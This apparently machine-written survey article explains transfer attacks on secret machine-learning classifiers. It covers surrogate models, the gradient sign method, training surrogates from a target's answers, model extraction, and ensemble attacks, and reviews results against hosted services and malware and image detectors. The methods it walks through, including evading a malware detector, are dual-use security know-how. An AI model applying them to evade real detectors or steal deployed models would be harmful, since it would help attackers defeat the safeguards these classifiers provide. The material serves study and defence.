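# Attacking secret classifiers through surrogate models: how well white-box attacks transfer

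## What white-box attacks need and how a surrogate supplies it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "malicious" or "harmless" for a file. A machine-learning classifier gets its behaviour from its parameters, a long list of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. Someone who alters an input very slightly, in the right way, can often make such a classifier give a wrong answer even though a person would still get it right. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

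The standard methods for finding adversarial examples are white-box attacks, meaning that they compute the examples from the model's own parameters. Companies that run classifiers as online services usually keep the parameters secret, so an outsider has only black-box access and cannot run these attacks on the classifier directly. The outsider can instead attack a surrogate, a different model whose parameters they have, and send the resulting examples to the target. An example transfers if the target also misclassifies it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models, the data and other factors. The more examples transfer to a target, the less protection it gets from keeping its parameters secret.

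### The loss, its gradient and the sign method

A classifier computes a score for each category and reports the highest-scoring category. A loss function, J(w, x, y), gives a single number for how badly the scores for input x fit the true label y when the parameters are w. Training adjusts w to reduce the loss, while a white-box attack leaves w fixed and changes x to increase it.

Both rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ. This gradient has one entry for every input value (every pixel, in an image), and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network.

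The simplest attack built on this is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(w, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε, the perturbation budget. Here the budget limits the change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). Some studies instead limit the overall length of the change (ℓ2) or the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1). Image studies usually give ε as a fraction of the 255 brightness steps, so a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel shift by eight steps.

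Suppose a linear malware detector takes four numbers from a file, computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄, and labels the file malicious if the score is above zero. For the malicious file (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), the score is 0.3, so the detector labels it correctly. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, here (2, −1, 3, −2). To lower the score with a budget of 0.05 per input, the sign method subtracts 0.05 from the first and third inputs and adds 0.05 to the other two. The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4, the largest drop possible within the budget. The new score is −0.1, so the detector labels the file harmless.

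If those weights are hidden, the attacker can use a surrogate instead, here one with weights (1, −3, 2, 0.5). The surrogate also classifies the file correctly, with a score of 0.2. Its weights have the same signs as the target's except for the last one, so the sign method moves three inputs the right way and the fourth the wrong way. The surrogate's score drops to −0.125, but the target's drops only to 0.1, so the attack fails. Doubling the budget to 0.1 and moving in the same direction lowers the target's score to −0.1, and the attack succeeds. The general condition that Goodfellow and colleagues give likewise requires that the perturbation have a positive dot product with the target's gradient and that ε be large enough.

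An example with four inputs understates the danger, because the possible change in score grows with the number of inputs. With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by ε·m·n. On images of handwritten 3s and 7s, which have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, the sign method at ε = 0.25 raised a linear classifier's error from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, so one large step can overshoot. The iterated version takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

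xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(w, xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

Clip resets any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to that limit. A common variant, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the limit.

More steps fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate, which can hurt transfer, so a high success rate on the surrogate is a poor predictor of success on the target. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed attacks at ε = 16/255 on a surrogate, the widely used image network ResNet-50. A single step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images, the older network VGG-16 on 54.6%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 11.9%. Ten smaller steps raised the rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but cut the other two to 36.5% and 7.5%.

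### Parameters, source code and degrees of knowledge

To evaluate a network's gradients, an attacker needs its architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect, and its trained parameters (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*). The source code alone is usually not enough, because it typically covers only the architecture and the training procedure. The parameters, which training produces, normally sit in a separate file. Without that file, the code describes an untrained network, whose gradients give no information about the deployed one. A thief who gets the code or the training data, but not the parameters, still has to train a similar model and hope that attacks on it transfer.

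Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple with four entries:

κ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the set of features the model takes as input, f the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and w the learned parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four, although computing an adversarial example does not require D once w is known. In this notation, the black-box attacker has (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), where a hat marks the attacker's own approximation. X has no hat because the attacker is assumed to know the feature set. This assumption is minor for images, whose features are pixels, but substantial for a malware scanner, because the vendor may also keep secret which properties of a file the scanner extracts.

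*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* then states the white-box attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses x′ to maximise the loss ℓ(y, x′, w), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and to each value of x′ staying in its permitted range. The black-box version is the same except that the attacker replaces w with ŵ.

An attacker between the two extremes knows the learning algorithm but not the trained parameters. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, classes this as limited knowledge because the attacker can only train a surrogate. Knowledge of the trained parameters is a separate level, which is unlikely in practice but gives defenders an upper bound on the damage.

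Surrogates can help even an attacker with full access to the target. Decision trees and other models with hard thresholds have no useful gradient, so one way to attack them is through a differentiable surrogate.

### Three ways to get a surrogate

The easiest way to get a surrogate is to download one, since developers publish many high-performing image classifiers with their parameters. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out an easily missed assumption in studies that use such models. If the public model was trained on data much like the target's, the attacker benefits from the overlap even without having the data. Most of the transfer attacks in their survey benefit from complete overlap between the two models' training data. They found none that assumed an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's,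 which they consider perhaps the most relevant case in practice.

An attacker can also train a surrogate from scratch, using the target's own training set if it is public or another sample from the same source. This lets the attacker choose the surrogate's design but requires labelled examples, tens of thousands for some tasks.

If the target accepts queries, the attacker can submit inputs, record the target's answers as labels and train the surrogate on them. Papernot and colleagues attacked commercially hosted models this way in 2016. The attacker can also use artificial inputs, chosen to locate the target's decision boundary.

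All three routes differ from query-only attacks, which use no surrogate. Some query-only attacks estimate the gradient numerically, by changing the input slightly and measuring how the target's confidence scores change. Others search at random for a change that helps. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and work back towards the original. These attacks don't depend on one model resembling another, but every adversarial example requires queries, and a service can charge for queries, cap them or treat a large number of them as suspicious. Suya and colleagues classify methods that combine a surrogate with queries as hybrids, for instance those that start a query search from a transferred example. A query-only attack's high success rate is therefore no evidence about transfer, and a hybrid's is only partial evidence.

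### Observations from 2013 and 2014

Surrogate attacks are as old as gradient attacks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector counted keywords in the file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might break the file. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector could almost always get a malicious file past it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The paper also tested an attacker who had only 100 sample files, a fifth as many as the target had trained on, with labels from the target. Attacks developed on surrogates trained on those files succeeded against the target only slightly less often.

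In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, published the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested how much the surrogate could differ from the target. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two disjoint halves, trained networks on each, and computed for each test image the smallest change they could find that fooled one network. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, got 26.2% of these examples wrong. A network of the original design, trained on the other half, got 5.9% wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. This transfer was weak, but when they enlarged the same perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of images.

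The smallest change that fools the surrogate moves the input just across the surrogate's decision boundary. The target's boundary is in a slightly different place, so the same change may not fool the target. Demontis and colleagues therefore use the full perturbation allowed to make the surrogate as confident as possible in its mistake.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found in 2014 that different models tend to make the same mistakes. They tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples that had fooled a deep network. When both models erred, the linear one gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Later experiments tested their explanation that models trained for the same task learn similar weights.

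### How studies score transfer

The usual measure is the attack success rate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses the stricter of two common definitions. It considers only the images that the target classified correctly before the attack and reports the share of these that the target misclassifies afterwards, so the target's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes for the attack.

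Other studies measure success differently. Wang, Ge and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the target's remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means a better attack. Suppose a target classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 200 of those 800 while the 200 original errors remain. The strict success rate is 25% (200 of 800), the rate over all examples is 40% (400 of 1,000), and the remaining accuracy is 60%.

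The difference appears in published results. Against one adversarially trained target (a model trained on adversarial examples to resist them), the weakest attack that Wang, Ge and colleagues list scores 39.7%, and most of the far stronger ones score within four points of it. Such similar scores are what one would expect if the target misclassified many of the images even before the attacks altered them.

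Budget and goal matter even more. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran one strong transfer attack, OPS, from a single ResNet-50 surrogate against three other image networks, using only images that every model classified correctly beforehand. The average success rates were these:

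| Goal | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 14.3% | 71.9% |
| Targeted | 0.3% | 11.7% |

The attack succeeded against the surrogate itself at least 95% of the time in all four settings. The same experiment could be reported as showing either "72% transfer" or "almost no transfer".

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the large budget used in much of the literature inflates the results. A change of 16 brightness steps in every pixel may damage the picture enough to confuse any model, even if the attack has not found a weakness that the models share. But in their own results, plain PGD with the same surrogate and budget averaged only 6.2%, so a large change alone is not enough to break these networks. The objection still matters to anyone asking why attacks transfer, though it matters less to an attacker who needs one wrong answer and does not mind some visible noise.

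Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent when a classifier has only two categories. If a detector can output only "malicious" or "harmless", any wrong output is also the one the attacker wants, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes. Success rates against a malware or deepfake detector therefore can't be compared directly with those against a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, even at the same budget.

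Some studies pool many surrogates. The average success rate across the pool estimates what an attacker gets from picking a surrogate at random. The multi-source upper bound is the share of inputs for which at least one adversarial example from the pool fools the target. It can be far higher than the average. For example, if ten surrogates each succeed on a different tenth of the inputs, the average is 10% and the upper bound is 100%. Mamede and colleagues compute the upper bound by checking every candidate against the target and keeping the best for each image. An attacker might approach that figure by submitting many versions of the same image, but with only one attempt would not know which version to send.

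## The first attacks on hosted classifiers

In 2016 MetaMind, Amazon and Google offered services that trained a classifier on a customer's data and hosted it. Papernot and colleagues trained surrogate models on the outputs of classifiers hosted by these services, then used the surrogates to create adversarial examples. The hosted classifiers misclassified between 79% and 98% of these examples. Those rates come from an easy task and a large perturbation budget, and later re-runs of the method have produced lower ones.

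### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

The attacker in these experiments has no large training set and sees no confidence scores, only the label that the target gives each input. Random inputs do not help. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with noise, the surrogate failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images in the task. Their method therefore starts from a few real examples:

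1. Collect a small set of seed inputs, for instance ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the input. For images this is usually a convolutional network, whose early layers look for small local patterns.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on the labelled inputs.
5. Make one new input from each existing one, add the new inputs to the set, and return to step 3.

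They called the fifth step Jacobian-based dataset augmentation:

S₍ρ₊₁₎ = { x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S₍ρ₎ } ∪ S₍ρ₎

Here S₍ρ₎ is the set of inputs after ρ rounds, F is the surrogate and Õ(x) is the target's label for x. The Jacobian J_F holds the rate at which each of the surrogate's output scores changes with each input value. The formula takes the row for the target's label, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by λ, usually 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is close to the fast gradient sign method, but the new inputs are used to query the target rather than to attack it. They lie in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, where more labels are most useful for training it.

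Each round doubles the set, so n seeds become n·2^ρ inputs after ρ rounds. A hundred seeds give 6,400 inputs after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a companion paper, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling. The set doubles as before for the first σ rounds. In each later round the attacker picks κ of the existing inputs at random, all with equal probability, and makes new versions of those only. The total is then

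n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds need 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries, and ten rounds need 3,600.

The companion paper also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds. Against a neural network, this raised the share of test digits on which surrogate and target agreed from 78.01% to 89.28%. The reversal may have helped because steps that always go in the same direction eventually push pixels out of their valid range. Adding reservoir sampling lowered the share to 82.90%, which was still higher than the original method achieved, and used only a small fraction of the queries.

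### Results on the hosted models

For the MetaMind test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After 36 hours the service returned a network with 94.97% accuracy and an undisclosed design. The team trained one surrogate starting from 150 other MNIST images and a second starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds of training, the surrogates classified 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly, which is poor for MNIST, but their adversarial examples still transferred well. The team used the single-step sign method at ε = 0.3 to alter 10,000 test images, and MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the examples made with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the second. The second result is more impressive because that surrogate's starting images did not come from MNIST.

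They repeated the attack on a network they had trained to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. At the same budget, the network misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the examples from each of three surrogates.

For Amazon and Google they again uploaded MNIST, and both services returned models with about 92% accuracy. This time they tried two kinds of surrogate, a neural network and logistic regression, a simpler model that computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. The hosted models misclassified these shares of the adversarial examples at ε = 0.3:

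| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The percentages are of all the examples, so they include the about 8% of digits that the models would have got wrong anyway. Amazon's documentation described its model as logistic regression. That makes the 96.19% less surprising, since the surrogate was also logistic regression and linear classifiers with hundreds of inputs are easy to fool. Google did not disclose its technique.

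### Why a better copy is not always a better surrogate

In the traffic-sign test, one surrogate started from 500 seeds and reached 60.12% accuracy, while the other two started from 1,000 and reached 71.42%. Attacks built on the less accurate surrogate transferred as well as those built on the others, or better. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's accuracy is not strongly correlated with how well its attacks transfer.

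They compared nine surrogate designs, all attacking a digit network at ε = 0.4. The most accurate surrogate shared the target's architecture, and its attacks transferred best, at 75.74%. The three designs without convolutional layers were the least accurate and transferred worst, at 43% to 54%. Among the other five, accuracy did not predict transfer. The least accurate transferred at 63.44% and the most accurate at 64.28%. An attacker can therefore use low accuracy to identify a badly chosen design, but not to choose among reasonable ones.

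A surrogate can misclassify many ordinary images and still have gradients that point in a similar direction to the target's. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the surrogates' gradients with the target's, pixel by pixel, and found fewer matches for surrogates whose attacks transferred less well.

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) re-ran the attack with over 100,000 queries and found a much wider gap. On digits, the surrogate's agreement with the target was 95.1%, but only 10.6% of targeted examples produced the chosen wrong answer. On traffic signs, agreement was 16.9%, yet 41.1% of targeted examples worked.

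### Transfer between learning techniques

The companion paper examined attacks in which the attacker's model and the target used different learning techniques. Besides neural networks and logistic regression, it covered support vector machines, which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples; decision trees, which apply a sequence of threshold tests; and nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image. All the models classified MNIST digits.

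Among models that used the same technique, logistic regression models were the most vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues trained them on separate sets of 10,000 images, and each model misclassified at least 94% of the adversarial examples made for the others. For neural networks the minimum was 49%, and the other three techniques were more resistant.

Examples made on logistic regression fooled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. The tree was the weakest target, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of examples depending on which model they were made on. The neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27%, and nearest neighbours was also fairly resistant. A majority vote of the five models gave limited protection, still misclassifying 44.14% of the logistic-regression examples.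 Examples made on the tree are hard to compare with the rest because the attack on trees changed the images only about a tenth as much as the other attacks did.

The attack probably transferred less well to the neural network than to MetaMind's classifier (84.24%) because ε was 0.25 here instead of 0.3, and transfer rises steeply with ε in that range. Against another digit network, Papernot and colleagues measured transfer rates of 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5.

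Fewer types of model work as surrogates than as targets. Neural networks and logistic regression could both learn to copy most other models from their labels. Support vector machines were poor surrogates, matching only about 12% of the labels from a neural network or logistic regression, little better than guessing among ten digits. Decision trees were the easiest models to fool but were hard to copy. A neural surrogate with both refinements matched only 48.62% of a tree's labels.

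### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences make the target's gradient useless to an attacker, which Papernot and colleagues called gradient masking. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier network, which leaves its gradients close to zero around the training images. The sign method then has no direction to follow, although the decision boundary may be as close to the images as before.

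A surrogate avoids this problem because it learns where the boundary lies from the target's labels and has ordinary gradients of its own. Papernot and colleagues found that the sign method failed when they computed it directly on distilled networks, but succeeded at every distillation setting they tried when they computed it on a surrogate.

They found the same effect with adversarial training when the training budget was small. The table gives the target's misclassification rate for attacks computed on the target itself and on a surrogate:

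| Training budget | Attack budget | Computed on the target | Computed on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the surrogate attack did better than the white-box attack, so the white-box test had overstated the model's robustness. Training at 0.3 stopped both attacks at that budget, and at 0.4 the surrogate attack was the weaker of the two. This suggests that the larger training budget moved the decision boundary itself.

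The researchers also tried to protect the Google model by adding adversarial examples to its training data and having the service retrain it. The retrained model misclassified every adversarial example made with a new surrogate. This was a weak version of the defence, because proper adversarial training generates new examples at every training step, which Google's service did not allow.

Researchers kept proposing defences of this kind for years. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, report that a stronger white-box attack defeated defensive distillation within a year. They add that, shortly after a leading 2018 conference made its acceptance decisions, several of the accepted defences turned out to rely on gradient masking.

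### How far the digit results reach

The experiments were blind only in part. Papernot and colleagues did not know what kind of model each service had trained, but they had supplied the training data, so they knew the classes, the image format and where to find similar images. An attacker facing a company's own classifier may know none of this. (Later researchers attacked a service with unknown training data, and without queries.)

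The allowed change to each pixel was also large. At 0.3, it was about 76 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with the 8 or 16 common in later work on photographs. A person can still read a black-and-white digit through that much noise, but it would visibly degrade a photograph.

Juuti and colleagues tested how much of the damage came from the size of the change alone. At a budget of 64/255, random noise changed the target's answer on 7.5% of digits, a single-step attack from the surrogate on 24.4%, and an eleven-step attack on 57.4%. The surrogate's directions were clearly more effective than random ones, but the success rates were well below those against MetaMind. They attributed the difference to the target, since MetaMind had never disclosed its architecture. They also pointed out a flaw in the original traffic-sign test. The dataset contains up to 30 photographs of the same physical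 sign, and the test did not prevent photographs of one sign from appearing in both the attacker's seeds and the test images.

Harder images make the attack more difficult. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, ran the augmentation with 100 seeds and 102,400 queries on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The surrogate had the same architecture as the target, which favours the attacker.

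| Dataset | Agreement on test images | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 77.5% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.4% | 43.7% | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate learned little about the target and gave the attacker almost no control over which wrong answer the target produced. The untargeted rate looks better, but some of it may reflect only the size of the change to the images, since there was no comparison with random noise. Both re-tests used a close variant of the original method, in which the augmentation steps away from the recorded label instead of towards it.

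### More faithful copies and their cost

Training a surrogate on a target's answers is one form of model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists it alongside methods that recover the parameters themselves. The simplest of these methods solves equations. In logistic regression, each confidence score gives the value of a weighted sum, so an attacker with enough queries can solve for all the weights. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated such attacks on the researchers' own models, hosted on Amazon's service. The approach scales badly to neural networks. Papernot and colleagues note that extracting a network with just 2,225 parameters took 108,200 queries.

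*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copied model's accuracy from its fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it agrees with the target, including when the target is wrong. Someone stealing a model to avoid paying for it wants accuracy, while someone planning adversarial examples needs fidelity.

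Their results also suggest why the augmentation did so badly on CIFAR-10. They gave the attacker the target's 50,000 training images without the labels, and trained the copy with a method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. The copy agreed with the target on 88.79% of test images after only 250 queries, and on 93.99% after 4,000. The target was a different network from Moshruba and Parsa's, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap from 24.4%. Real, relevant images appear to help the attacker more than 100,000 queries about synthetic ones.

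Even an attacker with the target's exact training data cannot train a perfect copy. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, Jagielski and colleagues found that the copy agreed with the target on about 93.4% of ordinary images and 67.1% of adversarial examples. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so each run produces a slightly different model. Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement to only 93.7% and 73.6%, because the graphics processor's arithmetic still varied slightly between runs.

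To do better, they recovered the parameters directly. Their method applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Along any straight line through the input space, the network's output is a series of straight segments with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker finds a kink and measures how the slope changes there in each input direction, which gives the relative sizes of that unit's weights. The attacker then uses further queries to determine the signs and linear algebra to recover the second layer.

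Recovering a network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and recovering one with 400,000 parameters took nearly 5 million. Every adversarial example computed on the recovered networks transferred, so the attacker effectively had white-box access. But the method needs the raw output scores at high numerical precision, so it fails against a service that returns only labels. Later researchers found ways to recover networks exactly from labels alone. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), however, the switches that such attacks rely on become exponentially harder to observe as a network gets deeper. The paper proposes a way to reduce the number of queries.

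Copies of real commercial services match the originals much less closely. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023), Liang, Li and colleagues copied services on the Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++ platforms that recognise emotions in faces or sentiment in text. Their copies agreed with the services on 63% to 85% of test inputs, even though the attacker could see confidence scores and query with inputs from the same collections as the test inputs. Querying with adversarial examples, the idea behind the 2016 augmentation, did little to improve agreement and sometimes reduced it.

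A provider can also try to detect the attacker's queries. Juuti and colleagues built a detector that tracks the distances between a customer's successive inputs and raises an alarm when the distribution of those distances no longer resembles normal use. It caught every extraction attack known at the time without a false alarm. *D-ADD* (2025) confirms that the detector works against Jacobian-based augmentation but reports that it misses attackers who query with ordinary images from another dataset. Papernot and colleagues had already noted that an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts.

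Adding randomness to a classifier's answers means an attacker needs more queries, but it does not prevent the attack. Moshruba and Parsa tested digit classifiers that convert each image into random pulses, so the same image can get different labels on different queries. The targeted transfer rate fell to 1.9%, but when the attacker sent each input five times and kept the most common label, it rose back to 12.0%, about the same as against an ordinary network.

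## From public image models to Clarifai

The attackers who tested MetaMind, Amazon and Google in 2016 had uploaded the training data themselves, and most of their images were handwritten digits. In the same year, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked Clarifai, a company that offers image classification online. They did not know what data or what kind of model Clarifai used, and its labels differed from those of the public models they worked with. They downloaded five public models, computed attacks on those, and submitted the resulting images to Clarifai, without first querying it to train a surrogate.

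Clarifai mislabelled most of the adversarial images, but making it assign a label the attacker had chosen was much harder. Attacks on one surrogate achieved this for 2 images in 100, and attacks on four surrogates together achieved it for 18 in 100.

### Five models and 100 photographs

All five models classify photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard research collection. Three (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152) share a design and differ mainly in their number of layers. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each have a different design. The team picked 100 photographs that all five models classified correctly, so one percentage point in the results is one photograph. For the targeted attacks, they hand-picked a wrong label for each photograph that was far in meaning from the right one. For example, the target for a picture of a viaduct was "window screen".

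Their main attack did not use the sign method. It ran Adam, an optimiser normally used for training networks, for 100 steps on the image itself. In the untargeted version each step lowered the surrogate's probability for the true label, and in the targeted version each step raised its probability for the chosen label. No fixed budget limited the change. The team controlled its size through the length of the steps and measured it afterwards as a root mean square deviation (RMSD):

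RMSD = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / N )

Here N is the number of values in the image, each between 0 and 255. The sign method at ε = 16/255 gives an RMSD of at most 16.

Attacks that made very small changes to the images rarely transferred. At an RMSD between 1.2 and 1.6, the untargeted attack fooled the surrogate it was computed on every time, but the other models still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. The team therefore took longer steps, which raised the RMSD to about 23, or 9% of the brightness range, a change large enough to see in a photograph.

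### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

At the larger perturbation size, untargeted examples made on one model fooled each of the others 61% to 95% of the time. Random noise with the same RMSD fooled the five models on only 14% to 33% of images, so most of the effect came from the direction of the perturbation. GoogLeNet was the most sensitive to noise, so a success rate against it is slightly weaker evidence of transfer than the same rate against a ResNet.

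Examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, slightly more often than examples made on the two larger ResNets (82% and 79%), even though those models share ResNet-50's basic design.

Targeted attacks, by contrast, rarely transferred. The attack produced the chosen label for all 100 images on its own surrogate, but for at most 4% on any other model. Larger changes to the images, with an RMSD of about 31, raised the highest rate only to 5%. With the original, smaller changes, the chosen label was among another model's five most likely labels for at most 11% of images.

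Part of this gap comes from the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack can transfer if the surrogate and the target have similar boundaries around the correct class, but a targeted attack also needs the same wrong class to lie across that boundary in both models.

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) later showed that the rest of the gap came from the attack method. Liu and colleagues had used the standard cross-entropy loss, −log(p), where p is the surrogate's probability for the chosen label. The slope of this loss with respect to the label's raw score z is p − 1. As p approaches 1, the slope approaches zero and the attack stops improving, even if the example is still too weak to transfer to another model. Zhao and colleagues instead used the loss −z, whose slope is always −1, and ran the attack for 300 steps. They also resized and padded the image at random before each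 gradient computation, so that the perturbation could not rely on the exact position of each pixel.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, this attack produced the chosen label for 62.7% of images at a perturbation limit of 16/255. Liu and colleagues achieved 1% with the same pair of networks and a larger perturbation. The two studies used different images and target labels, which affects the comparison somewhat, because Zhao and colleagues found that success fell from 83.8% to 52.8% as they moved the target label from the model's second most likely to its least likely. But the gap between 1% and 62.7% is too large for these differences to be the main cause.

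Targeted transfer still depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the improved method reached 11.2% against ResNet-50 but only 0.9% against Inception-v3, a more elaborate relative of GoogLeNet. The 4% ceiling of 2016 was therefore a limit of one kind of attack, but even the improved method failed for many pairs of models.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

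Liu and colleagues had a different remedy, the ensemble attack, which optimises one example against several surrogates together. For a targeted attack with k surrogates, the attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

−log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′)

Here pᵢ(x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the chosen label. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, d is the distance between the original and the altered image, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The team gave all surrogates equal weight and set λ to zero, again controlling the size of the change through the step length. In each of the 100 steps they computed a separate update for each surrogate and added the sum to the image. (Adjusting the weights has brought little since. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, two methods that do so averaged 67.1% and 65.3%, against 66.8% for the basic ensemble.)

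The team expected this to work because an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another one. A perturbation that has to work on four networks at once must rely on weaknesses they share, whereas one computed on a single network can exploit a quirk of that network.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned this intuition into a theorem by treating surrogates as training examples. Suppose that training can produce a whole population of models. The attacker would like to maximise L_P, the average loss over that population, but can compute only L_E, the average over the N surrogates at hand. Let x* be the best possible example within the budget. The transferability error of the attacker's example x′ is the loss it falls short by, and it has an upper limit:

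L_P(x*) − L_P(x′) ≤ 2 · sup |L_P − L_E|

The term on the right is the largest gap between the two averages over all inputs. For the kinds of network they analyse, one part of their upper bound on this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so using four times as many surrogates halves that part. A classifier trained on more examples does better on new ones for the same reason.

They also split the population loss for a two-class model with squared error into two parts:

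L_P(x′) = (f̄(x′) − y)² + Var f(x′)

The first part is the error of the average prediction f̄, and the second is the variance of the predictions across models. An attacker should therefore want surrogates that are easy to fool and disagree with one another, but cannot maximise both at once. The argument depends on the target belonging to the same population as the surrogates. That is a reasonable assumption for another ImageNet network, but much less so for a commercial model with different training data and labels.

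To test the ensemble attack, Liu and colleagues held out each of the five models in turn and attacked the other four. The table compares how often the ensemble attack and the best single-surrogate attack succeeded against each held-out model. In the targeted columns, both attacks changed the images by an RMSD of about 30. In the untargeted columns, the ensemble attack made smaller changes, with an RMSD of about 17 compared with 23 for the single surrogate.

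| Held-out model | Targeted, best single surrogate | Targeted, ensemble | Untargeted, best single surrogate | Untargeted, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 83% | 98% |
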